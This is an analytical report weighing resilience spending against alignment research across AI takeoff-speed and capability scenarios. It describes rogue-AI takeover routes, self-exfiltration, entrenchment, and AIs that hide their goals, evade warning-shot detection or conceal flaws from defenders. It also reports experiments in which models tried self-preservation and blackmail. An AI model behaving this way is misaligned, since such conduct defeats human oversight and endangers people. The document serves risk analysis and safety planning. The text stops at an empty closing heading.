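# How takeoff speed and AI capability affect the value of societal resilience compared with alignment research

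## Two ways of spending money against an AI catastrophe

Funders who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can pay for two broad kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend, so that a dangerous system is never built. Work on societal resilience prepares for the possibility that a dangerous system is built anyway, by making power grids, computer networks, food supplies and public institutions harder to cripple and quicker to repair. The two draw on some of the same budgets. Which buys more safety may depend on how fast AI abilities rise and how far a hostile system would outmatch the people trying to stop it.

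Both kinds of spending are meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. It would be an existential catastrophe if billions of people survived but could never again decide their own future. A year-long blackout that killed a million people would be horrific but not existential, because humanity could recover.

### Misalignment and rogue AI

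Engineers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than programming their goals directly, and the systems acquire tendencies that engineers cannot fully predict. A system is misaligned when those tendencies conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, describes two ways this happens. Sometimes the training target is a poor substitute for the intended one. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In other cases the target is sound, but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always leaving the coin in the same place, so going to that place earned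 the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests. Misalignment alone does not produce one. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system must be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computers or a power company's controls. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

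The Safety Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found early signs of the relevant abilities in existing systems, but not at a level that would let them escape control. Warnings had become stronger by July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. It reports that models in controlled experiments have, among other things, tried to preserve themselves, blackmail people and copy themselves to outside computers.

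### What each kind of money buys

Alignment research works on the AI system itself. One branch, interpretability, examines a model's internal workings for signs of deception or other problems. Another, scalable oversight, uses AI systems that people have some reason to trust to help them check systems too capable for people to judge alone. Researchers also vary the situations a model meets in training, which in the coin game would have meant moving the coin. All of this work is unfinished. The Singapore Consensus says that it is unclear how much practical value interpretability adds, and that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned. If this work succeeds, a dangerous system is less likely to exist at all.

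Resilience spending reduces the harm a dangerous AI system can do without changing the system itself. It can pay people to find and repair flaws in widely used software before an attacker finds them, or buy spare transformers and manual controls for a grid operator. It can also pay for DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences, so that an AI (or a person working for it) cannot simply buy the parts of a pathogen. Backup communications, such as long-range radio, would let governments and hospitals coordinate if the internet and phone network went down. Plans for producing food without industry would help if fuel, synthetic fertiliser and refrigeration all failed together.

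These measures act at different points on the path from an AI system to a disaster, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Changing what gets built or who gets access acts on the first two steps. Adaptation, in the paper's terms, acts on the last three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

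Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write scam emails aimed at the staff of an arms manufacturer.

- To *avoid* the attack, the company makes the names and contact details of its staff hard to find.
- To *defend* against emails that arrive anyway, it trains staff to spot them and lets very few people open the most sensitive files.
- To *remedy* a successful theft, it will have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the haul cannot rely on it.

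Bernardi and colleagues' scheme is based mostly on cases in which a human misuses AI, but it can also cover a rogue AI if the AI is treated as the attacker. They note that some cases of lost control involve no user. Of their two routes to avoidance, denying the attacker what it needs and threatening it with punishment, the second is much less obviously effective against software than against a criminal. In their example of lost control, institutions slowly hand over more and more decisions because AI seems efficient, until nobody can oversee the result. Their defences for that case include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish. This is alignment research, so the scheme does not by itself separate spending on resilience from spending on alignment. A clearer way to separate them is by whether the money changes the AI system or the world around it.

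Writers disagree on what resilience means. Bernardi and colleagues use the word for a society's capacity to adapt. RAND (2026), the American policy research organisation, proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that the term is controversial even outside AI. The Safety Report has the most usable definition, under which a resilient society can resist shocks, absorb them, recover from them and adapt afterwards. Resisting makes a shock less likely or less severe, absorbing keeps vital functions going while it lasts, recovering restores normal life, and adapting changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. The first three matter most for comparing budgets, so resilience here means society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from shocks. Hardening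 is the part of resilience that makes attacks fail.

The two schemes fit together fairly well:

| Measure | Avoid, defend or remedy | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Avoid: the attacker cannot get the material | Resist |
| Repairing software flaws, securing grid controls | Defend: the attack comes and fails | Resist |
| Dividing a computer network into sections | Remedy: an intrusion succeeds but does not spread | Absorb |
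| Backup communications | Remedy: people can still coordinate | Absorb |
| Food production without industry | Remedy: people eat while factories stand idle | Absorb |
| Offline copies of data, spare transformers | Remedy: damaged systems come back sooner | Recover |

Only the first two rows describe hardening. The measures in the other rows are for use after an attack has got through, and they help only if people are still free to use them.

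Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", and there is little concrete evidence that most measures would be effective in an AI setting. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. The examples in the Safety Report come from disasters and attacks that did not involve AI. If a generator kept a hospital ward running through one storm, it will probably do so in another, but this is weaker evidence that it would withstand an opponent that knows where it is.

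### Why the next dollar matters

The choice between funding alignment research and societal resilience should depend on the marginal value of the money, meaning how much the next sum spent on each would reduce the probability of existential catastrophe, rather than on which problem is larger. Heart disease kills many more people each year than malaria, yet another million dollars may save more lives if it buys mosquito nets, because a net costs a few dollars and cardiology already has large budgets. Marginal value usually shrinks as a field grows, since early money goes to the cheapest and most promising work.

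A small piece of arithmetic shows how the two kinds of spending relate. Leaving aside every other danger,

*chance of catastrophe = chance that a dangerous misaligned AI arises × chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe.*

Alignment research reduces the first factor, and resilience reduces the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the factors are 10% and 50%, which makes the overall risk 5%. If a grant to alignment researchers lowers the first factor from 10% to 9.9%, the risk falls to 4.95%. If the same grant is spent on resilience and lowers the second factor from 50% to 49.5%, the risk also falls to 4.95%, because both grants reduce their factor by one hundredth. The better use of the next sum is therefore the one that reduces its factor by the larger *proportion*, regardless of which factor is larger.

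Existing budgets offer only a hint about those proportions. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI systems that have escaped control, Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that the literature deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention. He argues that work on resilience is politically easier and can begin at once. If he is right, some cheap opportunities may remain, but a field can also be short of money because money achieves little there. The Safety Report's funding figures do not settle the matter, because they compare resilience with the building of AI rather than with alignment research. For example, the report lists seed grants of up to £4 million from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, beside $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The largest pledge in the list, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, also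 covers causes other than resilience.

Resilience also has benefits that the calculation leaves out, because it helps in disasters unrelated to AI. In March 1989, a solar storm brought down Québec's power grid for about nine hours. A much stronger storm could damage grids across whole continents, and the spare transformers and radio links that might help against a rogue AI would help then too. Food plans would help after a huge volcanic eruption, and DNA screening would help against a human terrorist. A government deciding what to build should count these benefits, but separately from protection against AI, for two reasons. First, most of them are lives and livelihoods saved in disasters from which humanity would recover anyway, so they add much less to the prevention of existential catastrophe than their size suggests. Second, they hardly depend on AI. A radio network is as useful after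 a solar storm whether AI abilities rise slowly or quickly. Counting all the benefits together can make resilience look like a good defence against AI when the calculation shows only that it is a good defence against other disasters.

Alignment research also has side effects, some of them unwelcome. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that methods for overseeing very capable systems could help developers build systems that people cannot monitor. Resilience work has a similar problem, since a tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

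### Three kinds of future, and one question

The second factor in the arithmetic, the chance that a misaligned AI goes on to cause an existential catastrophe, is not really a single number. It depends on what sort of AI has arisen and how much time people have. Gruetzemacher makes a related distinction between incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. For comparing the two budgets it helps to sort the futures that contain a misaligned AI into three scenario bands:

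- In a *fast takeoff to decisive advantage*, AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it so quickly that a misaligned system can take lasting control of the world before anyone mounts a response.
- In a *slow takeoff*, AI abilities still climb far past the human level, but gradually enough for people to see trouble coming and to change course or build defences.
- In the case of a *limited rogue AI*, the system can do serious harm, but governments and companies can still defeat it.

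Money for resilience might reduce the chance of catastrophe by very different amounts in these three bands, and so might money for alignment research. Those differences may or may not be large enough to change a funder's decision. A switch variable is one with plausible values that would reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a train that reaches the airport in 60 minutes and a car that takes 40 minutes on clear roads and 90 in heavy traffic. Traffic is a switch variable because it determines which option is faster. Rain is not, because it might add five minutes to the drive on clear roads, which still leaves the car ahead. If the traveller has time to check only one of them, traffic is the more useful one to check.

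Takeoff speed and AI capability may affect whether resilience or alignment research is the better use of money. If they do, a funder's choice depends on how probable each range of speed and capability is, and on how much the value of each kind of spending changes from one range to the next. If they don't, the funder can choose without any view on how AI will develop.

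## Takeoff speed and capability level as separate variables

How quickly AI capabilities rise and how high they go are separate variables. One AI system might improve enormously in two weeks but stop at a level that governments can still handle, while another might take fifteen years to reach a point where nobody can stop it. A funder comparing resilience with alignment research needs to consider speed and capability separately, because speed determines how much people can build once they see trouble coming, but whether what they build is any use depends on how capable the AI becomes.

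### Timing a takeoff

Takeoff speed here means how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. According to the research project AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) distinguishes only between a hard takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days, and a soft one, which may take many months or years. An eighteen-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale and soft on Sarma's. Both scales also depend on recognising when AI has reached human level, which is difficult if a system is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

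*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes roughly twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean much faster growth than today's. Christiano's reasoning is that in a slow takeoff, AI will already have been transforming the economy for several years before the most extreme growth begins.

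Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, generalised the test by comparing each doubling time with the next. If world output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. He calculates that the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and that the five since then have all had ratios below 2. A fast takeoff in this sense would be a sharper acceleration than the Industrial Revolution, although there may have been a comparable acceleration when people took up farming.

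Tests based on output can give odd results. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a future in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it, so output then jumps. A reply to the same post uses a simple model in which world output is the sum of what people produce and what AI produces, and AI output triples every year. With human output set at 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 1 to 3 and the total grows from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1 to 2, and ordinary human growth pushes that increase past a full doubling. The four-year doubling therefore comes first and takeoff counts as slow, though only just. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only a third of human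 output. The previous four years would have added only about a third to the economy, plus ordinary growth, so takeoff would count as fast. AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases, and the label depends on whether that rate is above or below about threefold a year.

Davidson's preferred measure avoids this by looking at what AI can do rather than what it produces. He counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion a day to meet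 the last condition. Davidson admits that nobody can measure most of this directly today.

Davidson's measure also ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, when AI can do virtually all human cognitive work. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives Davidson's forecast as about three years for AI to go from 20% to 100% of that work, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Some people had called such a future a slow takeoff, but on Bostrom's scale the part after human level would be moderate at the slowest.

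A fourth approach is to ask how many years of progress at the old pace fit into one calendar year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, applies this measure to technology in general. It develops the case of a century of progress in a decade, which is a tenfold compression. The measure is useful for thinking about institutions, because at that rate a law that takes five years to pass would arrive after fifty years' worth of new technology. It also applies to AI itself. If AI improves as much in one year as it did in the previous five, the compression is fivefold.

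A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work at the start of 2030 and all of it at the start of 2033. Over the next nine months, it improves as much as it had in the previous nine years and becomes far more capable than any human organisation. Regulators keep it out of most industries until 2035, when world output doubles in one year after decades of ordinary growth.

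| Measure | Reading | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to far beyond it | Nine months | Moderate |
| Sarma: human level to far beyond it | Nine months | Soft |
| Christiano: doublings of world output | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | Fast |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Three years | None |
| Compression of AI progress after human level | Twelvefold | None |

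A claim that takeoff will be slow therefore means little until the speaker says how speed is measured. For choosing between funding resilience and alignment research, a fixed number of months is less useful than the rough test behind the scenario bands, which is whether anyone has time to respond usefully. The boundary between fast and slow then depends on the response, since a software company can send out a repair within days, while a grid operator may wait years for a large transformer.

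### Arrival date and visible change

None of these measures gives the date when a takeoff begins. Human-level AI could arrive in 2028 and take twenty years to improve much further, or it could arrive in 2050 and far surpass that level within two weeks. Researchers often link arrival date with speed, but they disagree about the direction. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to go with a later arrival, because weak early systems do little to speed up AI research and people must do the work for longer. Christiano's essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", which he and Yudkowsky later discussed in a published exchange. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also links an early arrival with a slow takeoff (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually all human cognitive work). By contrast, Forethought's *Short Timelines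 Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* links a late arrival, around 2045, with a takeoff that is probably slower than if AI had arrived earlier.

These views can be reconciled. Davidson holds fixed how hard it is to train human-level AI, so more help from early systems makes it arrive sooner. But if AI research turns out to be harder than expected at every stage, human-level AI arrives late and progress beyond it is also slower. A funder who expects human-level AI soon therefore can't tell from the date alone whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

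Arrival date affects the comparison separately because it limits how much people can prepare before takeoff starts. A three-year programme that begins in 2027 is complete before a takeoff in 2031, even one that lasts only a day.

AI systems can also become much more capable before people notice any change, which is the point of Sarma's note. The phrase "intelligence explosion", which usually means a period in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, makes people picture sudden upheaval in the world, but takeoff speed refers to how quickly the systems become more intelligent. Sarma's distinction between ability and visible change is sound, but he also argues that if the systems have the right goals, a hard takeoff would be *less* disruptive than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. This second claim seems too hopeful. MacAskill and Moorhouse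 argue that even if alignment succeeds, rapid progress could bring new weapons and give a small group the means to seize power, and that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI.

Davidson makes a similar distinction between a takeoff in capabilities and a takeoff in impact, and either can be faster. AI might become extremely capable within months while regulation and safety worries delay its use for decades. Or regulation might prevent almost any economic effect until a misaligned AI suddenly takes power by force, in which case nearly all of the impact comes at once. Physical bottlenecks can also keep progress in capabilities from showing up in economic output. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of AI labour raises world output only about fourfold until technology improves or people acquire more equipment, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the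 bricks in a house.

*Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how a fast takeoff might look from outside. On the classic fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI creates technologies that would have taken people centuries to develop. Someone watching factories and power stations for signs of trouble would see very little until late in the process.

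This matters for resilience because growing ability sets the deadline, while visible change often prompts people to start work:

*time to respond = date when the AI could take control − date when people begin to act.*

A three-year takeoff leaves only six months to respond if nobody acts for the first two and a half years. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a reason to expect such delays. Weak AI systems that lie or try to escape will often get caught, in incidents he calls warning shots. More capable systems are better at predicting which attempts people will detect, so these incidents may become rarer even if the underlying problem remains, and people could mistake the decline for success.

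### Capability measured against defenders

Capability level here means how far an AI outmatches the people and systems that would oppose it. Carlsmith points out that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on both the AI's abilities and the opposition it meets, and that future defenders are likely to have AI tools of their own. An AI that hacks better than any human might get into most hospital networks as they stood in 2021, but it might fail a few years later if the hospitals had used AI to find and repair the same flaws. Carlsmith also warns that "better than human" does not mean "able to do anything". An AI can outperform the best individual scientist or general and still lose to a large, well-equipped organisation.

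A decisive strategic advantage is at the top of the scale. It is a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to take lasting control of the world. In Bostrom's definition, which Davidson quotes, the actor's advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Because the advantage is relative to others, nobody has one if everyone has an equally powerful AI, however powerful the AIs are.

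Takeoff speed affects how large a lead becomes. Cotra observes that a country six months ahead in AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if those six months became centuries of progress in weapons. If AI produces 400 years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead amounts to 200 years of weapons technology, roughly the gap between muskets and guided missiles. At four years of progress per calendar year, the same lead amounts to only two years, and armies today often fight with equipment much older than their opponents'. A fast takeoff therefore makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since progress may stop early or a rival may be only days behind.

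Gruetzemacher divides the scale at a similar place, where regaining control goes from "extremely costly" to "impossible". In the first case, people can still stop the AI, but they may have to shut down data centres, communication networks or even power stations to do it. In the second, the AI has gained a decisive strategic advantage. Gruetzemacher notes that this need not mean extinction, though people could never undo the result. A limited rogue AI falls in the "extremely costly" category, or in a lower one if people can defeat it with little disruption.

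Gruetzemacher thinks that preparation can turn some "impossible" cases into extremely costly ones. It makes sense to sort futures by how an AI would fare against the defences that would exist without extra spending, because whether more spending could change the outcome is then an empirical question. If a future counted as impossible only after every defence had failed, resilience would be worthless there by definition.

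Within the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. He sorts the adversarial ones by the AI's strategic capability and by its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure:

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **High strategic capability** | Self-exfiltration window | Rogue AI |
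| **Low strategic capability** | Nuisance rogue | Swarm of self-copying agents |

A nuisance rogue resists being switched off and may do real harm, but its operators can contain it. The swarm consists of many fairly simple agents spread across cloud servers and home devices. Each is easy to delete, but they copy themselves faster than people can find them all. In the self-exfiltration window, a highly capable AI has just escaped from its developer and still depends on a few computers that investigators could identify. If they don't act in time, it may hide copies of itself around the world and gain money and equipment. Gruetzemacher uses "rogue AI" only for an AI that has reached this last stage, while this report uses the term for all four boxes.

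Entrenchment is a useful addition because it explains why the same AI can be easy to stop at first and very hard to stop a month later. It also makes speed matter in a grid that has no axis for it, since an AI needs time to spread. For accidents, Gruetzemacher replaces strategic capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems involved depend on one another. The fast extreme is a cascade like a stock-market flash crash, in which many AI systems react to each other before a person can step in. The slow extreme is what he calls slow capture, in which institutions come to depend on AI over years, people lose the skills to manage without it, and they gradually lose control even though no AI has planned to take it.

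### Fast or slow, decisive or limited

Speed and capability level combine in four ways. In a *fast and decisive* takeoff, a company sets an AI to work on AI research in spring, and by summer the AI's successors are far more capable than any human team. The company sees excellent test results and does not discover that the AI is hiding its goals. People have a few months at most to prepare, and they spend that time celebrating. The AI then gains access to laboratories and factories, and a few weeks later it has weapons that no army can counter.

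A *fast but limited* takeoff starts the same way and then stalls. Carlsmith notes that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI can peter out, and that further gains may require more computing power or slow experiments in the physical world. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise separates whether progress speeds up from how far it can go before it reaches physical limits. For example, an AI might rewrite its own software for two weeks and become a better hacker than any human team, but then run out of easy improvements and need new chips for the next ones. It copies itself to rented servers and brings down payment systems in a dozen countries, but it has no factories or army. Governments cut off the servers and banks rebuild their records. The world loses a great deal of money but avoids disaster, even though this takeoff was as fast as many that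 end in one.

In a *slow but decisive* takeoff, each year's AI is only somewhat better than the last. Over fifteen years, companies and governments hand over research, transport, policing and weapons production. Sensible people take the warnings seriously, but any country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Eventually the AI systems run nearly everything and no longer need to obey. Having time to respond does not help much if people do not use it. Carlsmith compares such warnings with those about climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, and governments have discussed the issue at a high level since the late 1960s, but emissions are still a problem.

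Carlsmith separates five features of AI progress that people often treat as one: speed, a break with past trends, one actor getting far ahead of the others, explosive growth caused by feedback from AI research, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. He argues that any of these could make a difference but that serious risk requires none of them, whereas discussions of AI catastrophe often assume that it must begin with a sudden leap. Progress can be fast without AI-driven feedback, for example if developers already own enough computers to run a newly invented system in enormous numbers.

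Catastrophe also does not require a single dominant AI. Many misaligned systems could compete and cooperate with one another while people lose all influence. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human institution rules the world. None of these AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage, because none could defeat all the others. Counting them together is still reasonable when comparing budgets, because humanity would have lost control just as permanently.

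A *slow and limited* takeoff is the mildest combination. AI improves gradually for a decade and then levels off, or defenders' tools keep up with it. Simple self-copying agents infect badly secured cameras and routers, and steal money to rent more servers. Banks and internet providers have dealt with earlier versions for years. Some agents always survive, but they don't come close to taking control.

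The three scenario bands cover these four combinations. One band contains the fast, decisive futures. The slow takeoff band contains the slow, decisive ones, in which AI would gain an overwhelming advantage unless people used the intervening years to prevent it. The third band contains all limited futures, fast or slow, because defenders can win in all of them. A fast limited takeoff may still cause much more damage than a slow one, because nobody will have had time to practise.

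### Building before a takeoff and during one

Resilience measures also differ in when people build them. A grid operator can buy spare transformers years before there is any sign of a rogue AI, or it can order them after the first attack. Takeoff speed limits what people can build in response. For a programme that makes steady progress,

*share completed = (time available − delay before starting) ÷ time the programme needs,*

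with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%. Take a three-year programme to harden a country's power grid, and suppose that work begins on the first day of takeoff. After a two-week takeoff the programme is about 1% complete. After one year it is a third complete, and in a ten-year takeoff it is finished with seven years to spare. If the government needs six months to agree that there is a problem, the two-week figure falls to zero and the one-year figure to a sixth, while the ten-year takeoff still leaves plenty of time.

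Even if an emergency budget tripled the rate of work, the programme would be only about 4% complete after two weeks. Protection can also lag behind the share of work completed. Suppose the programme covers 300 substations and engineers have secured 100 of them after a year. An attacker who can choose its targets will attack the other 200, and if those are enough to bring down the grid, the year's work will not prevent a blackout, though it may shorten one.

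Measures built in advance avoid this race. Transformers that the operator bought in 2027 are in the warehouse whether the takeoff lasts ten years or a single day. Their usefulness depends on how capable the AI is. Against a limited rogue AI, a repair crew can fetch a transformer and restore power to a city. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might destroy the warehouse or prevent the crew from leaving it. Measures that people finish during a slow takeoff must also work against the AI that arrives.

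Some measures can be prepared in advance but still take time to use. A plan to disconnect a national network may have been ready for years, but if it needs a cabinet meeting, it will come too late to stop an attack that takes twenty minutes. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. He contrasts measures like this, which officials must authorise step by step, with automatic devices he calls circuit breakers. For example, stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings pass a safety limit.

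## Why resilience adds almost nothing against a fast takeoff to decisive advantage

The claim that resilience is nearly worthless in a fast takeoff to decisive strategic advantage needs more support than speed alone. Preparations finished before the takeoff will be in place however short it is, so the argument also needs a reason why the AI would defeat them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, makes the starkest version of this argument in *The Problem* (2025). The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. That nation would do about 200 years of thinking every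 week, and MIRI expects it to beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

MIRI accepts that thinking 10,000 times faster does not mean inventing things 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But a fast thinker can rely less on slow experiments, as designers of space probes do when they replace expensive trials with careful planning and cheap simulations. How large a lead this would produce is uncertain, but that doesn't affect the argument about resilience, which concerns only the futures in which the AI gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

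### Why preparations would fail

Defenders would have no time to respond. At the speed MIRI describes, an AI would do the equivalent of 27 years of thinking while a government deliberated for one day. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that people must develop the tools and plans for an AI crisis long before it arrives.

An intelligent attacker would go around whatever people had hardened, for example by targeting the substations that a grid programme had not yet secured. A solar storm, by contrast, strikes protected and unprotected equipment alike, so a utility that protects half of its transformers avoids roughly half the damage. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win but changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, describes a similar imbalance in cyberspace,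 where defenders must secure a vast number of possible entry points and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

People can recover from an attack only if the attacker stops. After the 1989 geomagnetic storm, engineers in Québec restored power within hours, and the storm did not return to damage the grid again. An AI in lasting control could keep breaking whatever crews repaired. Food production without industry might keep people alive, but they would still lose their future if an AI controlled them permanently. Gruetzemacher describes a milder version of this problem for AIs that people manage to contain. If governments reconnect their networks before they have eliminated the AI, hidden copies may start running again and restart the crisis.

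The defenders' own AI tools might also help the attacker. A power company could use copies of a misaligned model to look for flaws in its control systems, and the copies might report some flaws and conceal the rest. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. Spending on AI-operated defences could then do harm by giving the attacker access it would otherwise have had to gain for itself. Hand-operated valves don't have this problem, but they can protect only a small part of a modern economy.

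The argument rests mainly on the attacker being free to choose its target and still being present afterwards, both of which depend on the AI being far ahead. The lack of time matters least, because funders can pay for preparations now, and the danger of compromised tools depends on which tools people buy. MIRI itself thinks that an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down AI projects, could provide resilience against "limited AI mishaps", such as a wave of automated misinformation during a health emergency. Against a superintelligence, the switch would help only if governments used it soon enough to stop anyone from building one, which would be prevention rather than resilience.

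### Ten routes to control

An invented example shows how much the attacker's freedom of choice is worth. Suppose an AI has ten routes to lasting control and can try all of them. One success is enough, and the failure of one route makes no difference to the others. If each route works with probability *p* and *n* routes are open, then

*chance of takeover = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If each of the attacker's ten routes has a 90% chance of working (*p* = 90%), all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. A programme that completely blocks five of them raises this to once in 100,000, so the attacker's chance of success falls from practically 100% to 99.999%. If each route has only a 10% chance of working, the same programme lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 65% to 41%.

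| Chance that each route works | Takeover with ten routes open | Takeover with five routes open | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9999% | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 3% |
| 30% | 97.2% | 83.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 37% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 49% |

The comparison with alignment research depends on proportions, so the last column is the relevant one. In the top row, the programme has done half of all the work there was to do but achieved almost nothing.

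Blocking more routes helps little until the last one is blocked. If an attacker has ten routes that each work 90% of the time, blocking nine lowers the chance of success only to 90%, and blocking the tenth removes the rest. This reverses the usual pattern, in which early money does the most good. It also means that defenders must know every route. MIRI argues that people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack and still miss most of them. If nobody has listed an eleventh route that also works 90% of the time, blocking all ten known routes reduces the risk by only a tenth.

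Defenders could instead make every route harder without closing any of them. To reduce the attacker's overall chance of success to 50%, they would have to reduce its chance on each of the ten routes to below about 7%.

### Linked routes, limited attempts and exposure

Real routes would be correlated. All ten might require the AI to keep its data centres running, or to mislead the same officials. The attacker's overall chance of success is then lower than if the routes were independent, but blocking individual routes is even less useful. In the extreme case, either all the routes work or none do. If each has a 90% chance of working, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time whether it has ten routes or five.

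Hardening the step that all routes share is worth far more. If it halves the chance that this step succeeds, it halves the attacker's overall chance, however many routes there are. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests that people should keep a physical means of shutting down all large power systems, one that no cyberattack can bypass. A funder who believes such a bottleneck exists should pay to protect it before paying for many separate repairs. However, an AI that can invent new technology may find a way to avoid the shared step.

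Uncertainty about the attacker's ability has a similar effect to a link between the routes. Suppose experts think it equally likely that every route works 90% of the time and that every route works 10% of the time. If every route worked 50% of the time, the average of the two, blocking five routes would reduce the attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points. The correct estimate averages the reductions for the two cases, 0.001 and 24 points, which gives about 12. Almost all of that reduction comes from the case of the weaker attacker, which has a one-in-three chance of failing even without new defences and so hardly has a decisive advantage. The uncertainty is a reason to give other scenarios more weight, but it does not make resilience more useful against the stronger attacker.

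The AI might not be able to try every route. If it can attempt only two and knows which five the defenders have blocked, it chooses two open ones and succeeds 99% of the time, the same as without the programme. If it doesn't know and has to pick at random, its chance of success falls to 72%. A limit on attempts therefore helps defenders who can keep their preparations secret, which is hard when the AI can read their files or helped to write them.

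A failed attempt might also expose the attacker. Suppose the AI tries its routes one after another, and after each failure people have a 50% chance of noticing and shutting it down before the next attempt. If each route has a 10% chance of working, detection cuts the AI's overall chance of success from 65% to about 18%, a larger reduction than blocking five routes would achieve. If each route has a 90% chance of working, the AI still succeeds about 95% of the time. It can also try every route at once, as MIRI expects, leaving people no time to react between attempts.

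Exposing a threat helps only if people can still stop it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective once a rogue AI has spread around the world. One option he examined, shutting down the internet, would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative connections.

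Changing the assumptions can help defenders a great deal if each route usually fails. But if each route usually works, the changes that help depend on a shared weakness or on secrecy, which are both harder to count on against an AI with a decisive advantage. A serious objection must therefore give some reason to think that even a superintelligence would lack routes that usually work, or would have capable opponents.

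### Limits that bind any intelligence

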